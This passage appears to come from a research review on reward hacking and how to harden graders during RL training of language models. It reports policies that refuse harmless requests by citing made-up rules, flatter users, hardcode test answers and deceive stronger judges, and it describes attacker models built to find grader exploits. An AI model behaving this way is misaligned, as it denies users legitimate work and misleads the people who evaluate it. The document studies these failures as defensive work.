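The policy with the frozen critic was slightly more accurate, but Wu and colleagues call this advantage superficial because the policy gained it by stating fewer facts. Their criticism is fair if the aim is an informative biography, since the policy with the trained critic stated about five more facts, roughly four of them correct. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid errors could still reasonably prefer the frozen critic's result.

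The rate at which each critic caught errors is better evidence for continued training. By the end, the frozen critic's chosen claim was false only about 19% of the time, compared with about 40% for the trained critic. The two policies were about equally accurate, so most of the difference must come from the critics rather than from how many errors there were to find. The policy trained against the frozen critic had learned to avoid the kinds of error that critic looked for.

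The same thing happened with code. Over three rounds, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The effect on the policy's ability was small. Its score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the frozen critic (one more problem solved) and to 93.3% with the trained one (three more).

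*RLAC* depends on an accurate validator. When the validator gave random answers, the trained policy ended up slightly worse than before training. The method therefore suits tasks where a single point can be checked reliably and the difficulty is knowing which point to check. It is less useful when the main problem is a general quality, such as dullness in an essay.

### Rewriting the rubric

If the grader uses a rubric, developers can update the rubric without changing the grader's weights. Li and colleagues do this after a judge model detects an exploit. Other methods add criteria even when nobody has identified an exploit.

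*DR Tulu* (2025) trains a research assistant that searches the web and must support every non-trivial claim with retrieved evidence. A fixed rubric is hard to write for this task because its writer doesn't know what the searches will find. So during training, a language model compares several of the policy's current answers to the same question and writes new criteria that distinguish the good ones from the bad. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) derives new criteria by comparing an answer from the current policy with one from an earlier, fixed policy. This helps when an exploit has spread to all the current answers, because the fixed policy's answers still lack it.

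A new criterion takes effect immediately, without retraining, and a person can read it. But the model writing the criteria has to detect the problem. If that model shares the grader's bias toward confident prose, it may well write a criterion that rewards it.

Long rubrics also need pruning. *DR Tulu* keeps the criteria on which current answers differ most, because a criterion that every answer meets can't affect the update. But when a criterion has successfully stopped an exploit, every answer meets it, so it looks useless. If pruning removes it, the exploit can raise scores again. It would be safer to keep such criteria permanently, even if they haven't changed a score in weeks.

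### How a refresh can fail

**Old exploits can come back.** Retraining a grader's weights on new outputs can make it worse at judging older ones. Singh and colleagues compared graders trained only on the stronger group's solutions with graders trained on the weaker group's. When grading the weaker group's solutions, the first set's accuracy was between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the second's. The losses were small, but training will push a policy towards the outputs that the grader has become worse at judging.

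Continuing to train the old grader on new data, instead of training a new one, gave mixed results. On the stronger group's solutions, these graders matched new ones for one base model and trailed them by 0.7 and 3.3 points for the other two. On the weaker group's solutions, they beat the new graders in two of three cases. Pooling old and new comparisons, as Wolf and colleagues did in their best setup, is the simpler precaution. It also helps to keep a file of known exploits, each paired with an honest answer, and to test every new grader on that file before using the grader to train the policy.

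**The policy can return to an old exploit.** Suppose a grader overrates both flattery and length. The policy learns to flatter, labellers mark the flattery down, and the new grader penalises it. The policy then learns to write longer outputs instead. If the next grader trains only on these newest outputs, which are long but not flattering, it sees no examples of flattery being marked down, and the policy can go back to flattering.

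Wolf and colleagues connect this to a theory of predictions that change what they predict. In that theory, a reward model is stable if training a policy against it, labelling the policy's outputs and retraining the reward model gives the same reward model back. Repeated retraining will converge on a stable reward model if small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's outputs, and if the reward model's training meets some other conditions. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that the changes in outputs will be small. If one style scores 7.0 and another 6.9, lowering the first score by 0.2 can switch the policy to the second style. The runs by Wolf and colleagues show no clear cycling, even when the reward model was trained on only the newest data, but four rounds would leave room for at most two cycles.

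**Scores aren't comparable after the grader is retrained.** Each new reward model has its own arbitrary zero, so a policy whose average score falls after a refresh may have got worse or may just have a stricter grader. Developers need a fixed measure, such as an answer key or a judge that takes no part in training. Joint training is also harder at the start, because the grader hasn't learned anything useful yet. In Wu and colleagues' main biography run, the critic at first picked trivial or imaginary mistakes, and the policy's accuracy dipped from 65.3% to 64.1% before it rose.

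**The grader and the policy can settle on the same mistake.** Wang and colleagues argue that when graders and policies adapt to each other, they often stabilise blind spots instead of removing them. Retraining corrects the grader only where the new labels differ from its scores. If the labeller and the grader both overrate a certain kind of bad answer, the policy will produce more of it, the new labels will also be too high, and retraining will make the grader more confident in the mistake.

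From inside the loop, this looks like success. The grader agrees with its labels, the scores are high and steady, and another refresh changes nothing. By the theory above, the reward model is stable. Only a check that doesn't share the mistake can reveal it, so the quality of the labels limits what any number of refreshes can do. An attacker built to search for exploits can widen the range of outputs that get labelled, but it can't correct the labels.

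### Whether a changing grader favours reward-seeking

A more speculative worry is that repeated refreshes might select for what researchers call reward-seeking, a general habit of working out what the grader rewards and producing it. Each refresh removes the reward for a particular exploit, but a reward-seeking policy would not depend on any particular exploit and could adapt to each new version of the grader.

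*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives some theoretical support to the first half of this argument. It borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, under which how much a trait spreads or declines depends, roughly, on the covariance between the trait and the reward across the policy's outputs. In a small simulation, a trait that had no effect on the reward became more common when it happened to correlate with quality and less common when it correlated with poor quality. A trait that appeared in none of the outputs could not spread.

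Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, for the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. A toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking wins out over task-specific skills.

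These predictions are about variety in tasks and environments, so applying them to successive versions of one grader is an inference. I put less weight on it than on the failures above, because four versions of a reward model that mostly agree add far less variety than hundreds of different tasks.

 That makes the effect likely to be weak when refreshes are few.

Honest work also earns reward under every version of the grader. If retraining makes the grader more accurate, pleasing it becomes more like doing the task well, and reward-seeking loses its advantage over honest work. The worry is therefore strongest when retraining keeps changing the grader's mistakes without reducing them.

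Where the policy starts each round also matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reward-seeking begins at odds of 1 to 100,000 and that each round of training multiplies those odds by five. If the policy carries on from round to round, the odds after eight rounds are about 4 to 1 in favour, and most outputs show reward-seeking. If the policy restarts from the supervised model each time, every round ends at 1 to 20,000. Restarting, which Wolf and colleagues recommend for other reasons, would also prevent this build-up. Joint training never restarts the policy, so it is more prone to the build-up.

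Direct measurements of reward-seeking disagree so far. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run and taught each one that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Using this method on two policies that differ only in whether their grader was retrained would directly test whether retraining affects reward-seeking.

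## Training an attacker to find exploits first

Retraining the grader on the policy's own outputs corrects an exploit only after the policy has found it. Developers can try to find exploits earlier by training a separate model, the attacker, to search for them. They then repair the grader before the real run starts, or keep attacking and repairing it over many rounds.

The attacker learns by reinforcement learning, like the policy, but needs a different reward. If its reward were only the grader's score, it would often learn to write good outputs, because those score well too. The developer has to reward it for bad outputs that score well, which requires some evidence other than the score that an output is bad.

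### Using a second reward model as the sign

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, take that sign from a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, gives the attacker a reward of

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y)

for output y to prompt x. R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack (the target) and R₂ is the second model's score, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weight λ was between 8 and 12. The formula applies only when R₁ is above the average score of the starting model's outputs for that prompt, and any output below that threshold earns less than every output above it.

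The large weight makes Adv-RM favour gross failures over mild exploits. In an invented example with λ = 10, a nonsense output scores 0.5 from the target and −3 from the second model, so its reward is 0.5 + 30 = 30.5. An over-formatted answer scores 2 from the target and 0.5 from the second model, so its reward is 2 − 5 = −3. The attacker would move towards the nonsense, while an ordinary policy, which is rewarded only with R₁, would move towards the over-formatted answer. Bukharin and colleagues justify this choice with a test using a gold-standard judge, in which equal weights cut the attacker's success rate from 93% to 16% and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

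Once the attacker is trained, Adv-RM keeps only the outputs that pass the threshold and whose R₁ − λR₂ is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting model's outputs. It pairs each one with a fairly high-scoring output from the starting model and marks the attack as the worse of the two. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and then attacked the new model. They stopped after two rounds because the attacks no longer worked.

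No person labels these pairs. Adv-RM assumes that an output is bad if the two models disagree about it strongly enough. The gold-standard judge's scores supported this assumption for extreme cases. Disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with true quality on the attacker's outputs, but only −0.05 on the starting model's outputs. Disagreement also can't reveal a mistake that both models make.

### How often the attacks worked

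Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a standard test of how often reward models prefer the better of two responses. They counted an attack as successful if the reward model preferred the response that a judge rated worse. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Target | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 99 | 99 |
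| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79 | 76 | 82 |

For comparison, they also trained ordinary policies for three times the length that gave the best quality. By human judgement, those policies' outputs fooled the same targets only 18% to 24% of the time. The human evaluations used 50 pairs per method, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

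The 24% is far below the 83% of attacks on the same target that people judged successful. Part of the difference may come from the scoring rule, which counted a model judge's preference only if it chose the same response in both orders. But the target is itself a Llama model, so Llama 405B may well share some of its weaknesses. A developer who had checked this reward model only with Llama 405B would have thought it far more robust than it was.

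Attacks on one reward model worked poorly or not at all on the others, so a developer can't rely on a list of exploits found for someone else's grader.

### More stable training, almost the same benchmark score

Bukharin and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B policies against hardened and ordinary reward models. With the hardened one, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps. The runs were short, and policies trained against the ordinary reward model peaked after about 80 steps. In the experiments with a gold-standard judge, the policy's peak quality rose only a little, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. A simpler method, which trains no attacker and instead adds responses written for other prompts as bad examples, was a strong competitor, though its runs were less stable.

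This method's success is a little surprising, because the ordinary policies mostly wrote decent answers with quirks such as too much formatting, not the gross failures that the attacker found. It may work because the extra pairs lower the reward model's scores for unfamiliar text in general, which would remove some of the incentive to drift. Consistent with this, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) reports that policies stayed closer to their starting point when trained against reward models that had been hardened against several kinds of text manipulation. The gain in quality was modest. At one setting of the KL penalty, a judge model preferred the new policy's answers 46.3% of the time and the ordinary policy's 42.6%, with ties making up the rest.

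Adv-RM produced the best policy with about 1,000 pairs of attack data, and using more made the policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacker's outputs are too similar, so the reward model overfits to them. This is plausible because reinforcement learning tends to settle on whatever gets the highest reward, so another thousand outputs from the same attacker would mostly repeat the same few exploits. A second attacker with a different design would probably add more than extra outputs from the first.

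The hardened reward model scored 83.99 on RewardBench, compared with 83.29 for the ordinary one. It scored 2.9 points higher than the ordinary one on difficult chat comparisons and 1.1 points lower on easy ones. The overall gain of 0.7 points is hard to interpret because Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which checkpoint of each reward model to keep.

This score is weak evidence against Adv-RM, because a fixed benchmark contains few heavily optimised outputs and the three targets in the table also had excellent RewardBench scores. Anyone who judged Adv-RM by this score would probably have dropped it, especially since it takes about three times as much compute as ordinary training.

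Finding exploits doesn't always require training a separate attacker. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang use the reward model's own scores to steer text generation towards responses it misjudges, then use those responses to improve the model.

### A detector that gates the reward

Adv-RM repairs the reward model. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead leave the reward model unchanged and train a second network to detect responses that exploit it.

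The attacker is called the Hacker and the detector is called the Auditor. The Auditor is a small network, with 25 to 50 million parameters, that takes the reward model's internal activations as input and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. The activations contain information that the score leaves out. In a test on 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high scores, the reward model's average score was 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits. The Auditor's average estimates were 0.89 and 0.21.

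The Hacker's reward is the reward model's score plus 0.5 × log A, where A is the Auditor's rating of how genuine the response is. A KL penalty keeps the Hacker's text plausible. The log term is close to zero when the Auditor rates a response as genuine and very negative when it doesn't, so the Hacker has to score well without being caught. Beigi and colleagues also tried multiplying the score by a power of A. With that reward, 44% of the Hacker's outputs were verified exploits, compared with 71% with the log term, because good answers earn the multiplied reward too.

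The Auditor trains on genuine responses and exploits. The genuine responses are the preferred ones in the original preference data. The exploits are Hacker outputs that score higher than the preferred response and whose activations differ from the rejected response's in an unusual direction. These outputs have gained their score without becoming more like the response that people preferred. The Auditor also keeps training on up to 1,000 earlier Hacker outputs that were difficult for it to classify, so that it doesn't forget old exploits.

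When this contest ends, the real policy trains on a gated reward:

R(x, y) × A^γ

The exponent γ controls how severely the gate reduces scores, and Beigi and colleagues set it to 2 or 3 depending on the task. At γ = 2, a response with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its score, and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%.

This formula works only with positive scores. If an exploit scored −2, the gate would raise its reward to about −0.1, so a developer whose reward model gives negative scores would have to shift them above zero first.

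### What gating adds to retraining

Beigi and colleagues compared several defences. One retrained the reward model on the Hacker's outputs without a gate, which helps separate the value of the Hacker's data from that of the Auditor. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing visible tests by tricks such as hardcoding the expected results. All columns are percentages except helpfulness, which is a score.

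| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Plain reward model | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 72.8 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| Retrained on the Hacker's data | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Gated by the Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

Retraining on the Hacker's data accounts for 24.5 of the 31.2 points by which sycophancy fell and 24.6 of the 38.5 points by which code gaming fell. Gating accounts for the rest and also avoids most of the loss in helpfulness. But the gated policy still gamed the tests nearly five times as often as the model did before reinforcement learning.

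Adv-RM came third among these defences. Beigi and colleagues argue that its two reward models share biases from their training data, so they give similar scores to exploits such as flattery. The weight λ may also contribute, because it steers the attacker away from responses that both models rate fairly well.

Beigi and colleagues call a retrained reward model "a one-time fix that the policy can eventually route around", whereas the Auditor gates rewards continuously. This difference may not explain why gating beat retraining on the same attacker's data, because they also keep the Auditor frozen throughout the policy's training. Since the reward model is frozen too, the gated reward is a fixed function of the prompt and the response, just like the retrained reward model's score. If a policy can route around one, it can in principle route around the other.

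Other differences between the two defences could explain the gap:

- The Auditor trained through many alternating updates against a Hacker that was learning to evade it. The reward model was retrained on the Hacker's outputs, but no attacker then searched for the weaknesses that remained.
- The Auditor's training includes an extra loss term that groups exploits together and separates them from genuine responses. Without this term, the gated policy ended at 40.6% sycophancy and 26.2% code gaming, which cuts gating's lead over retraining from 6.7 points to 2.5 and from 13.9 to 6.1.
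- A gate can cancel nearly all of a response's reward. In a single score, an exploit's penalty can be offset by whatever else the reward model likes about the response.

The results are good evidence that this gate works better than this retraining, and the gap was similar in all three model families that Beigi and colleagues tried. But the results are not evidence that the gate works better because it adapts. A fairer comparison would give the reward model as many rounds of attack and repair as the Auditor had. Running both policies for much longer would also help, because the gap should widen if policies gradually find ways around a retrained reward model but not around the Auditor.

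### Repeated attack and repair

Better evidence against one-time fixes comes from graders that are programs. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6-Luna, a relatively weak model, to attack and repair the programs that grade 102 command-line tasks. One version of the method collected up to 15 successful attacks per task and then made a single repair. The other attacked again after every repair, for up to 15 iterations. Both checked that repairs still let legitimate solutions pass.

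Claude Opus 5, a stronger model that had taken no part in the repairs, then attacked the repaired graders with access to their code. It succeeded in 83.3% of attempts after the single repair, compared with 67.0% after ten iterations of repeated repair and 63.1% after fifteen. Repairs remove some exploits, but only a new attack on the repaired grader can reveal which ones remain. The success rate was still falling between ten and fifteen iterations, so more would probably have helped.

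The repeated version beat the single repair because the grader itself kept changing. This supports refreshing, not a frozen gate.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) applies the repeated approach to a learned grader that checks individual steps of a maths solution. The attacker rewrites a correct step and earns 1 if the new step is wrong and the grader accepts it, 0 if the grader catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. A program checks whether the new step is wrong by comparing it with a reference solution, so the labels don't depend on the grader. The two models take turns, with five updates each. Half of the grader's training examples are bad steps from current and earlier versions of the attacker.

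Juneja and colleagues then used the resulting grader to train a 12-billion-parameter policy. It scored 86.8% on a set of maths problems, compared with 83.0% when trained with the best rival step grader and 80.0% when rewarded only for the final answer.

### When the attacker stops finding exploits

Most of these methods stop when the attacker fails, but this doesn't show that the grader is robust, because there may still be exploits the attacker can't find.

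A developer learns little from an attacker's failure to find an exploit without knowing how good the attacker is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a serious exploit remains. If the attacker would find such an exploit 60% of the time, its failure lowers that chance to 29%. If the attacker tends to miss the same exploits as the grader and would find this one only 10% of the time, its failure lowers the chance to 47%.

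In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to attack and repair a program that grades GPU code. In one configuration, the attacker couldn't see the grading code and ran out of successful attacks after two iterations, so the grader counted as robust by the method's standard. The repairs reduced the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from the attacker's own family, from 76% to 20%. But Claude Opus 4.7 still exploited the grader in 61% of attempts, the same rate as before the repairs.

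An attacker also leaves gaps in the grader's training when it can't produce a certain kind of mistake. Juneja and colleagues found that their grader often accepted solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions. They suspect that their 8-billion-parameter attacker could rarely write convincing errors of this kind. In their tests, enlarging the attacker improved results more than enlarging the grader.

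Hardening against one kind of exploit may do little against another. Tamber and colleagues trained a reward model on four kinds of manipulation at once. After training, simple edits such as typos and swapped words succeeded 63% of the time, down from 93%. Word substitutions suggested by a language model, which were not among the four, still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%. These attacks needed more edits on average, 83 instead of 49, so a test that allowed only a few edits would have made the reward model look much safer than it was. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, an Auditor trained only on sycophancy reduced code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code reduced it to 19.6%.

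Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that top-ranked reward models also have weaknesses outside natural language, where Adv-RM's attacker doesn't search.

These limits apply to both main methods. Bukharin and colleagues did train a new attacker against each repaired reward model, which is a real test, but every attacker had the same design. When the last one failed, the two reward models may have stopped disagreeing, and any mistakes they shared would have remained. Beigi and colleagues do not report training a new attacker against the finished Auditor. They argue that it can stay frozen because it has already faced a Hacker trained to evade it, and ordinary training puts it under milder pressure. However, a real policy may train for longer than the Hacker did or start from a more capable model.

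Bukharin and colleagues' attacker, which had 8 billion parameters, may have been much smaller in scale than the one in *GPT-Red* (2026). OpenAI trained that attacker, which targets AI agents rather than graders, with about as much compute as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model.

A better test is to train a new attacker, with a different design, after the defence is complete. Researchers who hardened Go-playing programs did this, and the new attackers still won. An attacker's failure is more informative if it starts from the same model as the policy, because models of the same generation tend to find similar exploits, as Zhong and colleagues argue. Giving the attacker information that the policy won't have also helps. When Zeng and colleagues hid the grading code from the attacker used during hardening, Claude Opus 5 later succeeded in 91.2% of attempts, compared with 63.1%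 when that attacker could see the code. For graders that are programs, developers can also run automated tests for loopholes before any training starts, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes.

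## Giving a fixed grader more thinking time

Refreshes and adversarial training change the grader's weights, but a developer can also keep the weights fixed and use more computation for each verdict. This needs no new labels and takes effect as soon as the developer changes a setting. Graders that think for longer usually do better on fixed test sets. It is much less clear that they train better policies, and in the most detailed experiment so far, the policies learned to deceive a stronger judge as well.

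### Ways to spend more on each verdict

The most obvious way is to let the grader reason for longer. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) controls the length of reasoning with a token limit. A grader that reaches the limit must stop and state its verdict, with too few extra tokens to continue reasoning. Raising the limit improved accuracy on RewardBench for graders with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

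A developer can also collect several verdicts on the same output and combine them. This works only if the verdicts differ. A reward model gives an output the same score every time, but a reasoning grader can reason differently on each reading. Adding up the scores also separates outputs that would otherwise tie. Two answers that both get 8 out of 10 on one reading might total 251 and 243 over 32 readings, so the update rule can treat them differently. Liu and colleagues get finer scores with less computation by weighting each possible score by the probability that the grader assigns to it. If a grader gives an 8 a probability of 60% and a 9 a probability of 40%, the output scores 8.4 from a single reading.

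Finally, the grader can write criteria for each prompt before it scores any answers. This makes it decide what a good answer needs before a fluent one can distract it. But if the grader doesn't know that a certain kind of answer is bad, it probably won't write a criterion against it.

### What repeated sampling gains on fixed tests

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, combined self-written criteria with repeated sampling. Their grader, built at the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 27 billion parameters. On each reading, it writes a set of principles, criticises every response against them, and scores each response from 1 to 10. It does this up to 32 times, with the responses randomly reordered each time, and the scores are added up. Because the principles are new each time, each reading judges the responses by slightly different criteria.

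Average accuracy across the benchmarks was 67.9% with one reading, 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. Most of the gain came within the first eight readings, as we would expect if extra readings remove random errors but not consistent ones.

The total gain of 3.1 points overstates the benefit of extra readings, because the 67.9% baseline comes from a reading with some randomness in the choice of words, which voting needs. When the grader always chose its most probable next token, a single reading scored 69.9%, only 1.1 points below the score from 32 readings. Raychev and colleagues also found modest gains from majority votes over 5 or 16 reasoned verdicts, and decided that they weren't worth the extra computation during policy training.

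DeepSeek's researchers also trained a second model to predict which of the same 32 readings were right. Counting only the half that this model rated highest raised accuracy to 72.8%. But the second model learned from verdicts labelled as correct or incorrect, so some of this improvement comes from new information rather than extra computation.

The principles mattered at least as much as the voting. Without them, the accuracy of a single reading fell from 69.9% to 67.5%. The quality of the principles also mattered. In a preliminary test on difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles, 75.9% with principles it had written itself, and 77.8% with a selection of principles that had led to correct verdicts. Making that selection requires knowing the right verdicts, so Liu, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach their grader to write better principles.

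On RewardBench, 32 readings by the 27-billion-parameter grader did about as well as one reading by a 671-billion-parameter grader. But DeepSeek-R1, a general model that reasons at length, did worse on a sample of 300 comparisons than a 236-billion-parameter grader that had been through only the first stage of DeepSeek's training.

All these figures come from fixed test sets, and none of the responses came from a policy trained against the grader. The DeepSeek researchers left using their grader in reinforcement learning to future work.

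### Training policies against graders that reason

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, published that kind of experiment in March 2026. Their gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 outputs at its highest reasoning setting. The graders all started as Qwen3 models. The direct graders, described earlier, had up to 14 billion parameters and learned to predict the judge's scores. The reasoning graders, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. Reinforcement learning then mostly taught them to finish their verdicts in the right format.

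The researchers used these graders to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps. The gold-standard judge scored their responses to 1,000 prompts kept out of training.

The direct graders led to severe reward hacking at every size, and two common precautions didn't prevent it. Liu and colleagues tried KL penalties at four weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with the largest direct grader and the Llama policy, and the policy hacked the grader at every weight. They also had the gold-standard judge write a rubric for each prompt and gave these rubrics to the direct grader during both its own training and policy training, but the policies still hacked it.

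The gold-standard score kept rising with the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter reasoning graders. The table shows how closely each of the main graders agreed with the judge on a fixed test of 738 examples, and what happened to the policies trained with that grader. An agreement score of 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Grader | Agreement | Policies' gold-standard scores |
|---|---|---|
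| 14B, direct | 87.8 | Fell after an early peak |
| 14B, direct, with rubrics | 89.7 | Showed similar hacking |
| 8B, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 79.9 | Showed the worst hacking of the three effort levels |
| 8B, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Did better, especially for Qwen2.5 |
| 8B, about 982 tokens | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, full reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the judge's traces | 86.0 | Showed similar hacking to direct graders |
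| 4B, reasoning learned without the judge's traces | 85.1 | Showed similar hacking to direct graders |

Liu and colleagues conclude that more reasoning effort is crucial for training stronger policies, but they compared three separate graders, one for each effort level. To make the short-reasoning grader, they set gpt-oss-120b to low effort, collected its brief reasoning, and trained a Qwen3 model to imitate it. That grader was trained on about 125,000 examples, a quarter fewer than the full-effort one, and its examples included much less of how the judge reaches its scores. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer raised the token limit of one finished grader.

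The bottom two rows of the table suggest that reasoning isn't enough by itself to prevent hacking. These graders wrote out reasoning too, but they were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only matching the judge's score. The 4-billion-parameter one agreed with the judge almost as often as the one that had imitated the judge's reasoning (85.1 against 85.9), yet the policies trained against it hacked it in the same way they hacked a direct grader. An off-the-shelf Qwen3-4B did no better in reasoning mode. The scores it gave the policies rose quickly, while their scores from the gold-standard judge improved little.

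The grader's size also mattered. Policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning grader peaked higher than those trained with a direct grader of the same size, and hacked their grader less severely, but they still got worse as training went on.

### How the policies satisfied the gold-standard judge

The rising gold-standard scores were misleading. Liu and colleagues read about 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader and found the same trick throughout. The policy refused harmless requests, such as one for a short essay on personal habits, and cited a made-up rule to justify the refusal. It then added text that presented the refusal as the correct response.

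The judge was fooled even though its prompt already said that outputs crafted to win a high score should count as very poor. The researchers rewrote the prompt several times to target this trick, but the judge still failed to detect it. In one published example, the judge reasoned that the invented rule was real and that the policy was right to refuse, and it awarded a 9.

The trick also worked with GPT-4.1 as the judge on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares a system's answers with those of a baseline system. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing prompts, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The policy is an 8-billion-parameter model that refuses to write, so its higher score doesn't mean it is better at creative writing. It scored 39.1% on the harder prompts, which are mostly about software and maths.

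A second Llama policy did even better, scoring 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. Its grader had 8 billion parameters and compared pairs of outputs instead of scoring them one at a time. Among other tricks, the policy added requirements that the user had never asked for but its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's, and marked the other answer down for missing them.

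I think more thinking mostly changed which exploits training produced, rather than preventing reward hacking, and Gupta and Joshi read the result the same way. The reasoning graders seem to have blocked the exploits that worked only on small graders, and training then continued until it produced one that also worked on the judge. The gold-standard scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the policies had discovered an effective strategy.

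The exploit may have carried over because of how the graders learned. A small grader that imitates a judge's reasoning will also pick up some of the judge's mistakes. In the earlier model of bonuses and noise, imitation shrinks the bonuses that only the small grader gives and keeps those it shares with the judge. Training a policy against the small grader is then a way to search for the judge's weaknesses with little compute.

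If this is right, the effort levels in the table are hard to interpret. A higher gold-standard score may mean that the policy wrote better answers or that it deceived the judge more successfully, and the scores alone don't show which. The slow improvement before step 700 is ambiguous in the same way. If it was genuine, a developer who stopped training then would have benefited from the reasoning grader. Checking this would require a method that doesn't depend on gpt-oss-120b, such as having people read outputs from those earlier steps.

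There are limits to how far the deception spread. The policies trained from the two Qwen models didn't do as well on Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that another company's judge would not have. But the gold-standard judge was already a large reasoning model at its highest setting when it accepted these outputs, so more reasoning from the same starting point probably would not have led it to reject them.

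### Later experiments with other graders

Raychev and colleagues made a similar comparison in October 2026 and found that reasoning gave worse results. Their policies wrote two short stories for each prompt, and a grader chose the better one. The graders were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, some of which reasoned before choosing. The gold-standard judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on readers' votes for stories on Reddit.

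The reasoning graders were more accurate on the fixed test set at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the answer-only grader reached a higher peak. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which means winning about 67% of direct comparisons. After their peak, the policies trained with reasoning graders also fell further, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only graders.

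This result fits fairly well with Liu and colleagues' findings, though the two may seem to contradict each other. Raychev and colleagues' judge gives verdicts without written reasoning, so the graders had no reasoning to imitate and learned to reason through reinforcement learning on the verdicts alone. Liu and colleagues trained some of their graders in much the same way, and those were the reasoning graders that failed.

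The advantage of answering straight away may also be partly an artefact of the judge. An answer-only judge could share biases with answer-only graders, especially when all of them are Qwen3 models. Raychev and colleagues therefore asked a different, larger Qwen3 model to compare the best outputs from two of the settings. It preferred the stories from the answer-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5% (95% interval 42% to 63%), whereas the gold-standard ratings for those settings imply about 75%. At least some of the lead therefore seems to reflect the first judge's preferences. The winning stories also had obvious faults. In one setting, 94% of them began with the same line.

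Mahmoud and colleagues got a more encouraging result with GPT-OSS-120B, the same model that Liu and colleagues' policies deceived, as a grader with rubrics. As described earlier, the share of newly earned credit that a panel of other models rejected didn't rise on medical questions. It didn't rise on science questions either, where it stayed between 19% and 28%. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the final checkpoint, while the one trained with the weaker GPT-4o-mini had peaked at step 200.

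The rubrics may partly explain why the same model held up better here. A policy that refuses to answer can persuade a judge that its response is good overall, but it will struggle to meet criteria that require particular content. But the comparison doesn't test thinking time, because the two graders differ in much more than how long they reason. As we saw earlier, the panel preferred the starting model's medical answers when it judged them without the rubric.

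### Why accuracy on a test set can mislead

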